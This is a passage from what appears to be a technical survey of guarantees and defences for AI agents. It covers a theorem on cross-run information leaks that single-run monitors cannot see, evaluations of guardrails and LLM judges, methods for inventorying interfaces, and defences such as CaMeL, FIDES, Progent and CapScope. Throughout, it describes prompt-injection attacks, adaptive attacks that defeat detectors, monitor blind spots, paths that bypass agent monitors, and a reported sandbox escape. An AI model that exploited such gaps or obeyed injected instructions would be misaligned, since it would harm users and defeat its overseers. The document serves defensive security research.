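Unlike the filter theorem of Ball and colleagues, the proof needs no assumption about computing power, so a more intelligent monitor would not help. The exact line the policy draws between permitted and private information does not matter either. The theorem matters in practice only if violations are possible, which requires at least two runs that agree on everything the assistant may reveal but differ in what it discloses. If α ignored the choice of slot and everything else in the message, no assistant could break the policy.

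The theorem counts an alarm as false when the flagged run would comply with the policy if it were the only run. Suppose a monitor finds the sentence "avoid slot 10 because of the interview" in the assistant's written reasoning. Most people would consider an alarm justified, but by this definition it is false. The theorem therefore shows that acting on such evidence means flagging runs that, strictly, do not violate the policy individually. It does not rule out useful evidence of a leak in single runs.

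The statement that every run passed its monitor is therefore inadequate for this requirement even if it is true, just as a budget clause is inadequate if it limits room prices but not fees. If a company inferred from that statement that the assistant kept interviews private, a leak would be a boundary failure.

### Comparing runs or accepting false alarms

An auditor can detect violations by comparing runs. For example, the auditor could give the assistant two copies of a calendar with the same free slots but different reasons for the busy ones, and check whether it offers the same slots. The auditor can do this while the assistant is in use or in tests beforehand. The theorem does not apply, because the auditor sees both runs.

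Comparing runs gives a definite answer only if the assistant behaves predictably. A language model that picks at random between slots 10 and 11 may give different offers in two runs without revealing anything. The auditor then has to test whether the probabilities differ, which takes many runs. Pandey and colleagues prove that no finite number of samples can settle this with certainty for every possible agent, because a very slight dependence is almost indistinguishable from no dependence.

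The other way is to accept false alarms. A monitor could block every message the assistant sends after reading the reasons for busy slots. This would catch every leak of this kind but also block most of the assistant's legitimate offers. Developers can instead prevent the leaks with an information-flow defence that produces each offer from the free and busy times alone.

### Evidence from guardrails, judges and agents

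Pandey and colleagues divided authorisation failures into eight classes and assessed six guardrail designs against them from published descriptions, without running the software. Asking a person to approve each tool call covered none of the classes, Task Shield covered one, RTBAS three, and CaMeL five. Fides and SAFEFLOW covered seven, one of them with some false alarms. All six missed the scheduling leak. The theorem already implies that any design that examines single runs will miss it, so the survey's new finding is that none of the six compares runs. The survey cannot show how well the actual programs perform on the other classes, where bugs could make them worse than their descriptions.

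The researchers also asked nine language models to judge the assistant's actions one at a time, in ten versions of the scheduling case with three repetitions each. Eight judges never blocked an action in the leaking runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, did so in 3 of 30 cases, but it also blocked a harmless control in 1 of 30. All nine blocked an openly forbidden e-mail every time, so general leniency does not explain the missed leaks. When the judges saw both runs together, eight detected the leak in all 30 cases, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it in 17.

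This is good evidence that the judges failed because they hadn't seen the second run, rather than because they lacked ability. It is weaker evidence for using such judges as auditors, because the researchers chose which two runs to put side by side. The results table also has no figure for how often the judges would flag a harmless pair.

A further experiment, which did not test the theorem, used an agent built on Qwen3-30B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The agent shared calendar information under a limit on the total it could disclose. Each disclosure was permitted, but the total exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, the total exceeded the limit in 20 of 60 runs, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a guard that kept a running total, the limit was never exceeded, and the guard blocked none of 120 harmless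 control runs.

This failure can be seen in a single run, so the limit is an ordinary safety property and the theorem does not apply to it. The experiment still shows that individually approved actions can add up to a violation without an attacker, and that a guard that remembers the right information can prevent it. How often the violation occurs depends on the AI model, and an agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit in 60 runs.

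Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed none of the failures that the researchers tested it for. It ignored an injected instruction in all 10 trials, stayed within a narrow permission in all 10, and showed no sign of the scheduling leak in 80. With 95 per cent confidence, its failure rate was below 26 per cent on each of the first two tasks and below 3.7 per cent on the third. These results cover one model on a few artificial tasks, and they are evidence about the model's behaviour, not about any monitor. In these experiments, the researchers did not observe any agent leaking of its own accord through the blind spot that the theorem describes.

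The first analysis of the Claude trials reported a leak. When the researchers read the raw messages, they found that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions. Their software had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition, a difference that α should have removed.

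## Making an inventory of interfaces and assumptions

In most of the cases so far, people discovered a false assumption only after somebody attacked the system, tested it or suffered harm. Engineers can look for such assumptions earlier by making an inventory of the system's interfaces and what the guarantee assumes about each. They can start from the proof, a diagram of the system, the harms they want to prevent or a record of what the system did. Each starting point reveals interfaces that the others tend to miss.

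### Starting from the proof

The easiest entries to collect are the ones a proof's developers have already written down. The seL4 project publishes its assumptions about hardware and boot code, and Lean prints the axioms a theorem depends on. An engineer can copy these into the inventory and add the theorem's conditions, such as a 64-megabyte input limit.

This method finds only stated assumptions. Neither proof about WPA2 mentioned the installation of keys, so listing their assumptions would not have revealed the danger. Language models can help to find unstated assumptions in code. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) describes Creed, a tool that infers what a function's developer assumed and checks whether it holds. Creed could find 39 vulnerabilities in one evaluation, but a security researcher would have had to read up to 310 findings to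 identify them, about eight per vulnerability. A rival tool found only 21 vulnerabilities, but the researcher would have had to read only 3.3 findings for each.

### Starting from a diagram

A data-flow diagram shows a system's programs, stored data, and the outside people and services it deals with. Arrows show the data that moves between them. Engineers then draw trust boundaries, which are lines between parts that different people control or that deserve different degrees of trust. Every arrow that crosses a line goes into the inventory. In the travel example, one line separates the Airlock from the hotel. Payment instructions cross it in one direction and booking confirmations in the other.

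For AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) separates the AI model, the harness, the environment and whoever delegates authority to the agent. The harness alone may include memory stores, credential handling, approval gates and recovery procedures, each with its own arrows in the diagram. The paper also distinguishes people who are affected by the system but delegated nothing to it. A company that draws the diagram from its own point of view could easily leave out the customers whose orders its agent might delete.

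A diagram shows only the flows that the people who drew it knew about. If they forgot the database tool that a developer installed months ago, the diagram will have no arrow for it. Files are also easy to overlook, because one program may write a file that another reads days later. An arrow marked "price" looks correct even if the sender gives the price in pounds and the receiver treats it as euros.

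### Starting from possible harm

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method used in aviation and other high-risk industries. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) traces it to Leveson's accident model, which holds that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than with a broken part. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers and the things those controllers control, and ask how each control action could be unsafe. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

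*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes the kinds of unsafe action to look for. A controller may fail to act when necessary, act when it should not, act at the wrong time, or act for the wrong length of time. For example, an engineer who approves a coding agent's deletions might fail to approve an urgent one, approve a harmful one, or approve a request that the agent has since changed. An approval might also remain valid for a week when the engineer meant it for one command. A data-flow diagram would show a single arrow from the engineer to the checker, but not when the approval was given or how long it lasted.

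Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt the method to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, and although every tool works as designed, the email reveals why the meeting was moved.

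To anticipate this, the analysts list the people involved and what each values, then turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so disclosure is a loss. Colleagues value prompt notice, so late notice is another. From these losses Doshi and colleagues derive two rules that software can enforce:

- No e-mail may contain data that is private to someone other than its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent must e-mail each person attending it.

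They wrote a formal model of the system and used a program to search every run up to a fixed length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules and none with them.

The rules still depend on how someone labels the data. Doshi and colleagues specify that information derived from private information is also private. Read strictly, this makes the meeting's new time private, because it derives from the medical appointment that displaced the meeting. The first rule then forbids an e-mail that the second requires. Their search found runs that satisfied both rules, so the model presumably left out this dependence or let the user approve the disclosure. The inventory should therefore also include how derived data is labelled.

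STPA misses controllers that analysts leave out of their diagram, and they are likely to leave out their own tools. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to AI-assisted tools for safety analysis. The hazards it finds include unlogged language-model calls, governing rules that change between runs, and a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the analysis.

### Recording doubts and responsibility

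An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has some property, with evidence for each condition the argument relies on. It can also record doubts, which are objections that would defeat a claim if true. For example, someone might record the doubt "a hotel could charge a saved card" under the claim "the record includes every payment". The doubt stays open until someone answers it with evidence or accepts the risk. Recording doubts keeps a team from forgetting known problems, but it doesn't uncover objections nobody has raised. People who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so it helps to have someone else look for objections.

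Ciliberto and colleagues arrange the assumptions behind a contract as a tree. The top node is the claim that the world stays safe while the contract runs. The nodes directly below it are the six assumptions of their world-safety theorem, including coverage, fidelity and adequacy.

Each assumption branches into more specific ones. For payments, the family's record remains a valid upper bound only under these conditions:

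- Only the payment routine can add to the register of instructions, and nobody can remove or alter an entry.
- The routine registers each instruction before sending it, and the provider accepts instructions from no other source.
- The provider keeps every charge within the limit in its instruction.

Engineers can prove that the routine works in this order, but only the payment provider can ensure the last condition. The tree therefore marks how the parties deal with each assumption, using four tags that can be combined:

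| Tag | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A mathematical argument establishes the condition from stated premises | The routine registers instructions before sending them |
| Assigned responsibility | A named party undertakes to keep the condition true | The provider limits each charge |
| Mitigation | Tests, monitoring or other measures reduce the risk | The Airlock compares a hotel's reply with the request |
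| Accepted risk | The parties know about a possible failure and proceed anyway | The contract may omit something the family cares about |

Before signing, the parties can record who is responsible for each remaining assumption, what evidence supports it and what happens if it proves false. A mismatch between the payment instructions and the provider's statements, for instance, could trigger a refund from reserved money. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that such a refund is itself a tool, so it needs its own argument for coverage, fidelity and adequacy. They also warn that a promise to take responsibility for a failure does not replace evidence that the failure won't happen. For example, if a provider refunds an overcharge a month later, the family has still gone over its budget.

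The tree has an advantage over the other methods because a theorem proves that its first-level assumptions are sufficient. If they are all true, no forgotten assumption can make the conclusion false. But fidelity is a claim about everything that can happen during the contract, including events nobody has imagined. A team must therefore still search for unknown interfaces within the fidelity branch, where it could list the payment provider but forget the saved card. The published trees are illustrations, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave practical testing to later work.

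### Comparing the list with what happened

People can also check an inventory against a record that the control did not produce, such as a bank statement or a database's own log. An event in that record with no matching entry in the control's log shows that someone missed a path. Toyoda and colleagues used a kernel record this way to find actions that bypassed agent monitors. *Agent-Warden* (2026) describes a kernel-level tool that also tracks files, so it can link an agent's process to a program that later reads what the process wrote.

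An independent record covers only the paths used during the recording, so a week's log can miss a job that runs every quarter. It is also limited by where it is made. For example, a kernel record from a developer's computer does not show what a remote service did with a request.

### An inventory for a coding agent

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its order system under two rules written in English. The agent must not delete customer orders without an engineer's approval, and it must not send customer data outside the company. An AI model has translated these rules into logic. A permission checker decides which tool calls may run, and a proof shows that it allows only those that satisfy the formal rules. The checker relies on a classifier to label whether outgoing text contains customer data. Some tools run on remote servers and others on the developer's computer.

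| Interface | What crosses it | Assumption | Condition | How to test it | Who is responsible | When to check again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English policy to formal rules | Meaning | The rules forbid everything the company meant to forbid | Adequacy | Try cases with agreed answers, such as an unapproved deletion | Data-protection officer and whoever approved the translation | The policy changes |
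| One run to another | Small disclosures | Messages that are harmless separately reveal no customer data together | Adequacy | Compare runs that differ only in customer data | Data-protection officer | Another agent gains access to the data |
| Checker to remote tools | Tool requests | The checker and the tool interpret each request in the same way | Coverage | Give both the same unusual requests and compare | Tool supplier | The tool or request format changes |
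| Tools to database | Changes to orders | A call changes only what its description allows | Coverage | Run calls on a copy of the database and compare it before and after | Database administrator | The database's structure changes |
| Engineer to checker | Approvals | Each approval is current and applies to exactly this request | Fidelity | Alter a request after approval and see whether the checker refuses it | Security team | The approval software changes |
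| Classifier to checker | Labels | Text with the label "no customer data" contains none, even in code or another language | Fidelity | Send invented customer data in many encodings | Classifier supplier | The classifier or the AI model changes |
| Agent to local tools | Commands and file edits | No local tool can reach the database without passing the checker | Isolation | Match the database's log against the checker's | IT department | A developer installs a tool or receives a password |
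| Agent to job scheduler | Jobs that run later | Later jobs also pass the checker | Isolation | Schedule a harmless job and look for it in the checker's log | IT department | The operating system or scheduler changes |
| Agent to the checker's files | Edits | The agent cannot change the checker, its rules or its log | Isolation | Try to edit each file from the agent's account | IT department | File permissions change |
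| Agent to the AI model's provider | Everything the agent reads | No customer data reaches the provider unless the company permits it | Isolation | Inspect a sample of the text sent | Purchasing department | The provider or its terms change |
| The checker's proof to the running program | Code | The compiler, runtime and operating system preserve the behaviour in the proof | None (a separate assumption) | Fuzz the compiled checker and compare it with its formal description | Checker supplier | Any of this software changes |

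The row for the language model's provider is easy to forget, because engineers tend to think of the model as part of the agent. Ciliberto and colleagues note that an external provider receives whatever the agent sends it, even if every tool call needs a proof.

The table has no row for the web pages and files that the agent reads, because the checker treats every deletion request the same way, even one prompted by an injected instruction. If the company also relied on a classifier to detect injections, the table would need another row.

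Some of the people in the table cannot keep their assumption true on their own. The IT department is responsible for local tools, but any developer with a database password can install one. The department therefore needs to be able to block such tools, or at least detect them by matching the two logs. The company could mark the classifier's row as mitigation, because testing cannot cover every encoding. It might accept the risk in the row on repeated runs if comparing the runs costs too much.

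### Estimating what is missing

Two people who make separate inventories can use the overlap between them to estimate how many interfaces they have both missed. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch on one day and counting the marked ones in a second catch. If the reviewers find *n*₁ and *n*₂ interfaces, with *m* in common, the estimated total is

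*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one reviewer finds 12 interfaces, another finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 8 of the first one's 12, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer also found two-thirds of all the interfaces, there are 12 × 10 / 8 = 15 in total. Together the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14, so they both seem to have missed one.

This method, called capture-recapture, assumes that the reviewers work independently and that each is equally likely to find any of the interfaces. Suppose instead that the system has 10 obvious interfaces, which each reviewer finds with a probability of 90 per cent, and 20 obscure ones, which each finds with a probability of 10 per cent. On average, each reviewer finds 9 + 2 = 11, and the lists share 10 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.1² = 8.3. The formula then gives

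11 × 11 / 8.3 ≈ 14.6,

although there are 30. The reviewers' results would look almost the same as in the first example. Interfaces that neither reviewer could find, perhaps because both worked from the same diagram, do not affect the numbers at all.

Studies of software inspection confirm that capture-recapture estimates of defect totals tend to be low. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared estimates with the known number of defects, between 15 and 29, in each of eight requirements documents inspected by professionals at NASA. With fewer than four inspectors, no method was accurate enough to be useful. With three, the method the researchers judged best typically gave a total 27 per cent too low. They recommend a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. *An Experimental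 Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) also attributes underestimates to assumptions that software development does not fully satisfy.

These studies counted defects in documents, and interfaces may be harder to count consistently. If two reviewers have 8 interfaces in common but recognise only 6 of them because they worded the other two differently, the estimated total rises from 15 to 20. Once the reviewers agree on the matches, a small overlap is a good reason to keep searching, but a large one is weak evidence that the list is complete.

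AI reviewers can produce many inventories at little cost, but they often miss the same things. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had AI models search 20 software projects for bugs, then compared the findings with 2,457 bugs that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. On average, 57 per cent of the findings from one run of GPT-5.6 Luna also appeared in another run. A run found only 7.6 per cent of the bugs that the maintainers fixed, although capture-recapture, which estimates the total number of bugs from the overlap between runs, would suggest that each run found more than half of them all.

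Other AI models mostly found and missed the same bugs as Luna. They found 87 per cent of the maintainers' bugs that all nine Luna runs had found, but only 5 per cent of those that no Luna run had found. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models are more likely to make the same errors when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Most of the extra bugs that the AI models reported in the *PROBE* experiment were real, so the models and the maintainers seem to have noticed different things. Bugs that appear only in a specific environment made up 10.8 per cent of the maintainers' fixes but 4.7 per cent of the AI findings. This is worrying because an inventory of interfaces is about how software depends on its environment. A company would probably learn more from an AI model, a database administrator and someone in the accounts department than from three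 AI models.

### Searching an open system or building one with few interfaces

No method can show that an inventory of an open system is complete. A coding agent on a developer's computer can start any installed program, and each program may have its own passwords and network connections. A company making the inventory would have to find all of these programs, passwords and connections, and keep finding new ones.

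Alternatively, the company can begin with an agent that can affect nothing and add one channel at a time. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest a sandbox with no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. Its only network connection, if the contract allows one, would be to the AI model's provider. The inventory then starts with the channels that were deliberately opened. Engineers must still examine the services at the other end of each channel and the sandbox itself, since OpenAI's models escaped from one.

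A forgotten interface is also easier to notice in the closed system. The agent cannot use a channel that nobody opened, so a developer soon complains that a task does not work. In the open system, a forgotten path to the database stays unguarded, and nobody may notice until it causes harm.

Limiting an agent this way makes it less useful. Doshi and colleagues accept this and recommend agents for specific tasks, partly because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that might do anything. The approach works well for a calendar agent with three tools. It is less suited to a coding agent, since developers want it to run unfamiliar programs, but the company can still deny that agent access to the order database.

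### Keeping the inventory current

An inventory describes a system on a particular day, so a software update can make an entry false even when nobody has changed the agent or its rules. Toyoda and colleagues found that ActPlane, the kernel-level control, worked on one version of the Linux kernel but failed to load on two others. A company that updated its servers could lose such a control while its inventory still listed it.

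A new AI model can have the same effect, for example if it can write encodings that the classifier misses. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses STPA to derive a rule for this situation. If a model's capabilities exceed what its safeguards were calibrated for, the system must detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

The last column of the coding agent's table lists changes that should prompt a new check, and software can detect many of them. Before each session, a program could compare the installed tools, software versions and permissions with those at the last review, and refuse to start the agent if they differ. A dependency tree then shows what to re-examine. If a payment provider changes who may submit instructions, Ciliberto and colleagues follow the branches from that condition to every contract whose proof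 relies on it, and do not recheck the other proofs.

Changes at outside companies are harder to detect, because a hotel can add a service fee without telling anyone who relies on its old prices. A contract can require a provider to announce such changes, and a company can repeat its tests on a schedule in case the provider forgets. For the family's travel agent, the test could be a small trial booking every month.

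## Designing interfaces that preserve a guarantee

Engineers can list the assumptions behind a guarantee, and they can also redesign the system so that the guarantee depends on fewer assumptions or on ones that are easier to test. For AI agents, researchers have tried restricting the available actions, preventing untrusted text from influencing the agent's decisions, requiring a proof for each action, delaying the effects of actions, and checking the final result.

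### A short list of possible actions

PocketFlow is a small framework for building agents. In the version that Moon and Varshney verified, the language model can return only four kinds of action, each with inputs of a fixed type. The software reads files only inside a workspace folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps.

The theorem behind this uses two descriptions of the software, an abstract model M of safe behaviour and a detailed model I of how the software operates. In each, a step starts in state *s* with an action *a*, produces an event *e*, such as reading a file, and ends in state *s′*. The policy Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*) holds if the step is acceptable. When the software rejects an action, the event has no outside effect. The theorem has two premises:

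- Every step of M satisfies its policy, Π_M, whatever actions the AI model chooses.
- I refines M. This means that they start in matching states, and that every step of I from a matching state corresponds to a step of M with the same action, a matching event and a matching end state. If the step of M satisfies Π_M, the step of I must satisfy its own policy, Π_I.

It follows that, however the AI model chooses its actions, every step of I satisfies

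Π_I(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s′*).

The proof starts with any run of I. By refinement, M has a matching run with the same actions. Every step of that matching run is safe by the first premise, so by refinement every step of the original run is safe too. This holds for any sequence of actions, so it doesn't depend on the AI model's aims or abilities.

This conclusion covers only modelled events. To extend it to real effects, Moon and Varshney assume "effect exclusivity", meaning that every outside effect available to the agent passes through the typed actions and appears in the model as an event. If a tool contains ordinary Python code that can open a network connection by itself, the assumption is false and the theorem does not cover that connection. People must also trust the verifier, the compiler, and the program that turns the language model's text into a typed action.

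The broader the permitted actions, the less the guarantee rules out. If one of the actions is "run this shell command", the theorem still holds, but it puts little limit on what the command does. Even a harmless-looking command can be very broad. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, give the example of pytest, which runs a project's tests. It loads the project's own code, so an agent with permission to run tests can run whatever code a contributor has put there. Typed actions also don't restrict meaning, so an agent that may send messages to the family may send them false ones.

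### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Even when an agent is limited to a short list of actions, a prompt injection can still choose among them. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. For example, if a parent asks an agent to find the check-in time in the hotel's latest e-mail and send it to Grandma, CaMeL fixes those steps before the agent reads the e-mail.

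1. A planning model receives the request but no e-mails. It writes a short program that fetches the e-mail, extracts the time and sends it to Grandma.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the e-mail in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A second language model, which has no tools, reads the e-mail and returns the time.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it.
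5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares these tags with a security policy. If the call does not comply, it runs only if the user approves.

If the e-mail contains a hidden instruction to send the family's passports to a stranger, the second model may obey the instruction, but it can only return text, and no line of the program sends passports. The attacker can still change the text that Grandma receives. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the division between two language models to a design Simon Willison published in 2023.

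In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report the results CaMeL's developers obtained on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with planted injections. CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, and none of the injections of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

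*Kairos*, a paper by another group, reports a much lower completion rate for CaMeL than its developers did. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, CaMeL let through only 0.2 per cent of attacks but completed 38 per cent of tasks when there was no attack, against 82.7 per cent for the undefended agent. The lack of a person to approve blocked actions probably explains part of the difference from the developers' result, and the developers had also used a different language model.

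The CaMeL paper also demonstrates two side channels, which leak information without sending it openly. In one, a program's visible actions depend on private data. For example, if the program fetches a public web page once for every unpaid bill, the page's owner can count the bills from the requests, although no request contains private data. In the other, an attacker's text causes an error that stops the program only if some private fact is true, so the absence of the next request reveals that fact. The paper also discusses a third channel, timing, which CaMeL's implementation mitigates.

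A plan written in advance also works badly when the next step depends on what the agent reads. "If this e-mail is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" is a simple case, and "do the tasks on my to-do list" is a harder one. CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but users tire of these requests, as the 93 per cent acceptance rate in Claude Code suggests.

### Labels that follow the data

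FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the agent plan one step at a time and labels everything it handles. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (the set of people who may read the data). Anything that combines a trusted item with an untrusted one is untrusted. If Anna, Ben and Clara may read one document, and Ben, Clara and David another, a summary of both has the label

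{Anna, Ben, Clara} ∩ {Ben, Clara, David} = {Ben, Clara}.

Before a tool call runs, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. One basic rule requires a call with serious consequences to depend only on trusted data. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient is one of that data's permitted readers. A finer rule might require a message's recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted text in the body.

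Applied naively, these rules would soon leave an agent unable to act, because once it had read a stranger's e-mail, everything its language model wrote afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores a tool's result in a variable whenever reading it would make the label of the agent's context more restrictive, and gives the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can then send a question about the variable to a second model, which has no tools, and limit the form of the answer. A yes-or-no answer to "is this a meeting request?" lets the e-mail's sender influence the agent by at most one bit, which a policy may allow. An attacker could cause an unwanted calendar entry but could not supply a new recipient for the family's passports.

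The formal guarantee covers direct flows of data. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be two possible collections of stored data that agree on everything public, and let *g* be the effect of one particular sequence of steps. The guarantee is that

*g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) also agree on everything public.

Because *g* is the same on both sides, this property does not cover what an observer learns from *which* sequence the agent follows. The scheduling assistant that offers slot 11 only when its user has an interview leaks information this way. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property that would cover these leaks, but it would forbid almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read anything private.

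With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With policy checks switched off, injections succeeded against all the planners tested, including FIDES. With policies enforced, FIDES completed about 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used OpenAI's o1. These results depend on data being labelled correctly when it enters the system. Narisetty and colleagues note that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if its label has been forgotten, which is the more dangerous default.

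### Rules about tool calls

Engineers can add privilege rules to an existing agent with less rebuilding. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes rules that specify which tools an agent may call and with which inputs. Software checks each call against the rules and blocks any call that matches none.

A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

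A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver checks whether a change to the rules only narrows what the agent may do, and any other change needs approval. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an e-mail. The list asks the agent to post a summary of recent e-mails on Slack, a messaging service, so the agent needs approval to read more e-mails and post messages. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model that writes the rules can restrict messages to that recipient without approval. One of the e-mails then asks the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if this request fools the model, letting the agent send e-mail would expand its permissions, and the approver can refuse.

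Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. However, Shi and colleagues set the approver to accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user. With that setting, the solver's check prevents nothing, so the result is evidence about how well GPT-4o writes rules, not about the guarantee. In the *Kairos* experiments with GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded 11.5 per cent of the time against Progent, compared with 47.0 per cent without a defence.

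Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that only alter the agent's text and attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one product. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantee depends heavily on the rules being correct and complete, and that people easily make mistakes when writing them.

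CapScope, a system by Bouras and colleagues, prevents untrusted text from expanding a coding task's permissions. It uses a language model to predict which files and commands the task will need, based on the user's request and the project's file names. It fixes those permissions as an upper limit before anyone opens a file, then gives each sub-agent only some of them. Injected text may still influence which permissions an agent requests for a sub-agent, but it cannot raise the limit. In their example, the output of a sabotaged test contains an instruction to replace a signing key in the source code. The sub-agent that reads this output may run tests but may not edit source files, so the replacement fails.

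The researchers tested CapScope on five Python repair tasks, with injections in five types of location. The injected action took effect in 3 of 75 runs under CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the three other permission schemes. CapScope completed 68 of 75 repairs, and the others completed 68 to 72. Its remaining weakness is that the initial prediction may grant too much permission. CapScope supports interactive approval of extra permissions, but the researchers disabled it in the experiment.

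### Attackers who know the defence

These success rates mostly come from tests on fixed sets of attacks written before the defence existed. Detectors of malicious text also looked strong on such tests. Narisetty and colleagues describe how other researchers attacked twelve published defences that tried to recognise injections or train models to resist them. The original papers had reported almost no successful attacks against most of these defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve.

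Narisetty and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack on Progent. They wrote an injection that presented the malicious action as a routine step with prior approval, hoping that the model that writes Progent's rules would permit it. Both the agent and the rule-writer used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and the table gives average attack success over three runs:

| AgentDojo tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
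|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, which suggests it was a poor attack. The researchers think the milder wording meant to reassure the rule-writer also made the agent less likely to obey. The test used one attack template and eight user tasks of each type. The office tasks add nothing to the comparison, because the small model did not follow those injections even without a defence.

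Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent, and each task needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

A somewhat stronger test, AutoDojo, uses a language model to rewrite each injection over six rounds. According to *Kairos*, 7.7 per cent of these attacks succeeded against Progent, compared with 52.4 per cent against an undefended agent. The attacking model saw only whether each attack succeeded, so a specialist who studied the rules might do better.

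So far, rules outside the language model have held up better under adaptive attack than detectors have. A plausible reason is that an attacker can beat a detector just by finding wording it misclassifies, whereas beating a fixed rule requires achieving the goal with permitted actions or getting somebody to change the rule. But nobody has tested these rule-based systems as thoroughly as the detectors, which failed under that testing. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on this approach, accept that their result does not establish how strong the approach is.

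### A proof for every call

A rule has to anticipate every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. Ciliberto and colleagues compare this with driving, where a crash is easy to define but it is hard to list every situation in which braking, steering or accelerating would cause one. The Airlock therefore allows any call that is proven to preserve the clauses of its contract, instead of using a list of permitted calls. If a clause sets a budget of 2,000 euros, for example, the agent can divide the money among hotels as it likes, with no separate limit on each payment. Clauses can even be conditions that no program could decide by itself, because the Airlock only has to check a proof.

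Finding and checking a proof takes time, during which the world may change. The Airlock handles this by repeatedly running a control step, which monitors the contract and ends it if waiting any longer might break a clause. The agent bases its proof on a particular view *v* of the record and chooses a number *n* of control steps that may pass before the call. It must prove that

for all *s* and *s′*, if View(*s*) = *v*, C(*s*) and D_ctrl^≤*n*(*s*, *s′*), then the call is safe to start from *s′*.

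Here *s* and *s′* are states in which the contract is active, and D_ctrl^≤*n*(*s*, *s′*) means that *s′* can be reached from *s* in at most *n* control steps. If more than *n* steps pass, the proof expires and the agent must submit another request.

Under isolation, the remaining assumptions do not involve the agent. While a tool runs, the world *w*, the record *s* and the tool's internal state *r* determine what happens next. Isolation requires that the agent can influence these only by requesting a call, that the call's input is fixed when the tool starts, and that *w*, *s* and *r* then develop independently of the agent's computation.

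If the same call is made with none of the agent's processes running, the starting values, the input and everything that governs what happens next are unchanged, so the same history is still possible. Anything that can happen during a call with the agent present can therefore also happen without it, which is why one check of coverage and fidelity is enough for every agent. The argument still requires one assumption about the agent's access, but none about its intentions.

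This guarantee is the most general in this section and takes the most preparation. Someone has to write the contract in logic, describe each tool's possible effects and justify those descriptions. Even a safe call does not run if the agent cannot find a proof for it.

### Holding effects until more is known

The first step of an attack can look exactly like ordinary work. In an example from *Kairos*, an online setup guide tells a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Many projects use hooks for legitimate reasons, so a monitor that must allow or refuse the hook immediately is likely to make mistakes.

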